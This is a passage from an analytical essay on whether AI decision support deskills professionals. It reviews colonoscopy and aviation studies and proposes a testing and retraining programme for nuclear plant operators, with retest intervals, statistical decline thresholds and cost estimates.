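Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 examinations by thirteen Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was completely removed. The study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

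| Doctors, working without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors kept learning for well over a year between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

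A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI, and doctors who already detected many adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this result reassuring but notes that the study covered one hospital and that developers of the AI took part. The editorial also wrongly states that the decline in the Polish study mainly affected less experienced doctors, because all 19 doctors in that study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

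### Whether simulator training protects operators

No published study appears to have examined whether licensed nuclear operators lose diagnostic skill after working with AI. Bye still treats this as an open question in 2026, and also asks whether a generation of operators that has only ever monitored could intervene. The Halden experiments measured how automation affected licensed crews during a test, but not how years of using it affected their skills.

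Nuclear operators are arguably better protected from losing skills to automation than pilots or doctors are. Pilots and doctors practice on the job by landing aircraft and examining patients, so automation takes away real practice. Most reactor operators never face a serious accident and learn to handle one only in a simulator, so AI in the plant can't take that practice away.

Operators train extensively. American operators must complete a requalification programme at least every two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. In the simulator part of the operating test, a crew handles several faults while evaluators watch how it diagnoses them, follows procedures and communicates. Operators also show that they can do individual tasks. Crews train together to practise dividing the work and questioning each other. Plants also hold emergency drills that include staff from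 outside the control room.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, candidates for a licence took written and oral examinations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. After the accident, the NRC changed its rules to require simulators for operating tests and requalification (*Novices as models of expert operators*). An older NRC report found strong justification for using replica simulators in licence examinations. It found less empirical support for using them in training, although experts considered them the most effective training method.

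For emergencies, the reply is persuasive. It is weaker for the small faults that operators diagnose on shift. Suppose an operator works through 30 such faults a year in the plant and 20 in the simulator. If AI supplies the diagnosis first in 24 of the 30, the operator's unaided practice drops by almost half:

(30 − 24) + 20 = 26

Simulator sessions don't easily replace this practice. The operator knows that a fault is coming, and an afternoon session can't reproduce six weeks of seal wear in real time. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, but those in Casner's study who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

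### AI in the training simulator

In October 2026, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions announced that they would put AI into GSE's training simulators. According to Halldale, instructors will be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language and have the software build it. The software will also summarise each crew's performance, adapt quizzes to the trainee and explain the plant's physics during a session. Nuclearn separately plans to use simulator data for its own products, including decision support for operators.

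The announcement contains no results, so the project has not yet shown that operators learn more or keep their skills longer. Scenario writing is the most promising part, because if instructors could write a new fault scenario in an hour instead of a week, crews could practise on a much wider range of failures than the familiar ones.

The explanations could do harm if trainees see them too early, because a trainee who reads why leak-off is rising no longer has to work it out. A wrong explanation could also teach every crew the same mistake. An instructor should check the explanations and hold them back until the trainee has committed to an answer. A fair way to test the product would be to train some crews with it and some without, then give all of them faults that none had seen, without AI.

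### A programme for one plant

A plant can't keep all of its operators' old skills, and some aren't worth keeping. It should start with the skills its safety case depends on, such as noticing a wrong diagnosis, and the skills the crew would need if the plant switched the AI off.

Before a plant introduces AI support, it should measure how well each operator diagnoses a set of simulated faults without it. One case could be the slow rise in leak-off from pump A. An operator who answers well names both possible causes, a worn seal and a drifting transmitter, and asks for a separate flow measurement. Evaluators should score the checks as well as the final answer, because the pilots in Casner's study often noticed a problem without checking it.

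A plant with two reactors should introduce the AI at one first. Skills may change for reasons other than the AI, such as retirements or better training, and those changes would also appear in crews at the second reactor. The NRC's SACADA database of licensed crews' training scenarios might provide a further comparison with the years before AI.

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) recommends regular training and manual problem-solving for control-room staff. A plant could schedule manual work by hiding the AI's diagnoses from the crew on one shift in ten. Engineers would still see the diagnoses and would call the control room about anything urgent. But this would provide little practice, because an operator who sees 30 faults a year would see only about 3 of them on those shifts.

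For slow faults, operators would do better to record their own diagnosis before the software reveals its answer. This takes a few minutes and lets them practice diagnosis again on nearly every slow fault. It also shows how often each operator is right. For fast faults, the display should show everything at once.

**Crews should practise with an AI that stops, misses a fault or gives wrong advice.** Stein reports that in aviation, training with deliberate automation failures works better than just warning people that failures happen, though it doesn't eliminate automation bias. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This is sensible in a simulator, but in a working plant the bad advice could cause an accident, and Bainbridge warned that artificially frequent failures would make operators distrust the system.

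The plant should also rehearse a long outage of the tool by running for a week without it. Engineers' skills can fade too, and this would show whether they can still screen the readings themselves.

The plant should **retest operators at fixed intervals**, but the best interval isn't known. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* tested groups of emergency doctors at different times after simulator training in rare procedures. Performance was 15 per cent lower after six months and no better than untrained doctors' after four years. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* cites some studies in which skills lasted 14 months and others in which they declined within six. Few studies were designed to isolate skill decay, according to *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*. Six months is a reasonable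 interval to start with, and the plant can adjust it after a few rounds of testing.

**Set the decline that triggers action.** Suppose 20 operators diagnose 12 faults each, 240 in all, and get 80 per cent right before the AI arrives. If the results are independent, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of:

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 240) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

A fall of 6 points or more would then happen by chance in about one retest in 20, or once in ten years with two retests a year. A real fall of 10 points would trigger action about 86 per cent of the time, but a real fall of 6 points would do so only half the time. The same calculation for one operator gives a standard error of 16 points, so an individual's score can drop a long way by chance.

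| Result without AI | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 points below the first test | Continue |
| 6 points or more below | Give every crew more unaided practice and retest in three months |
| Still 6 points or more below | Show the AI's diagnoses only to engineers until the score recovers |
| Below the level the safety case assumes | Stop relying on crews to catch the AI's errors, and add another safeguard at once |

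Taking the AI away from crews who have lost skill leaves them with neither the tool nor the ability to work without it. Until they regain their skills, the plant could put an extra engineer on each shift and stop a pump that may be faulty earlier than usual.

Each test needs different faults of similar difficulty. If the second set is harder, evaluators will mistake the added difficulty for a loss of skill. Half the operators can start with one set and half with the other, so that evaluators can compare how difficult the two sets are.

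### What the programme costs

If each fault takes 20 minutes, two tests a year would take 20 operators a total of 160 hours. At the earlier figure of $200,000 a year per operator, or roughly $100 an hour, that time would cost $16,000. Testing them one at a time in the full simulator, which is already busy, would use about 8 per cent of its 2,000 hours a year. Casner and colleagues suggest that computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain cognitive skills, so much of the testing could move to a desktop computer.

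Instructors' time will probably cost more, since each round needs new faults. A staggered introduction also delays the AI's benefits at the second reactor. These costs are small compared with an unnecessary shutdown, but they recur every year, and managers may be tempted to cut them after several years without a decline. The plant should therefore include them in the price of the AI when deciding whether to buy it.

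### Operators who have never worked without AI

The programme depends on operators having skills to measure before the AI arrives. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The nuclear industry has a severe problem retaining the large group of people it originally hired, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *FY 23 ION-Based Approaches to Address Labor and Knowledge Retention* (2024). Many of the people who could teach diagnosis without AI may therefore leave as the tools arrive.

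A test that only measures decline can't show whether a new operator is competent. Someone who gets 60 per cent of diagnoses right in both the first and fifth years shows no decline, but may never have been good enough. The plant therefore needs an absolute standard, which it could base on its present operators' scores. It should record those scores before the operators start using AI, because it can't collect them afterwards.

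New operators could learn to diagnose faults without the tool and start using it only after passing an unaided test. During training, they could still use AI to find practice cases. A search tool could give a trainee the readings from 50 past seal failures, more than most operators see in a career, and show the cause of each failure only after the trainee had diagnosed it.

The less experienced doctors in Pedersen's study detected no fewer polyps after using AI than before, which is somewhat reassuring. But each had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so they were not true beginners. A plant that gives trainees AI from their first day can't rely on that result, and would have to test them without AI well before they take charge of a reactor.
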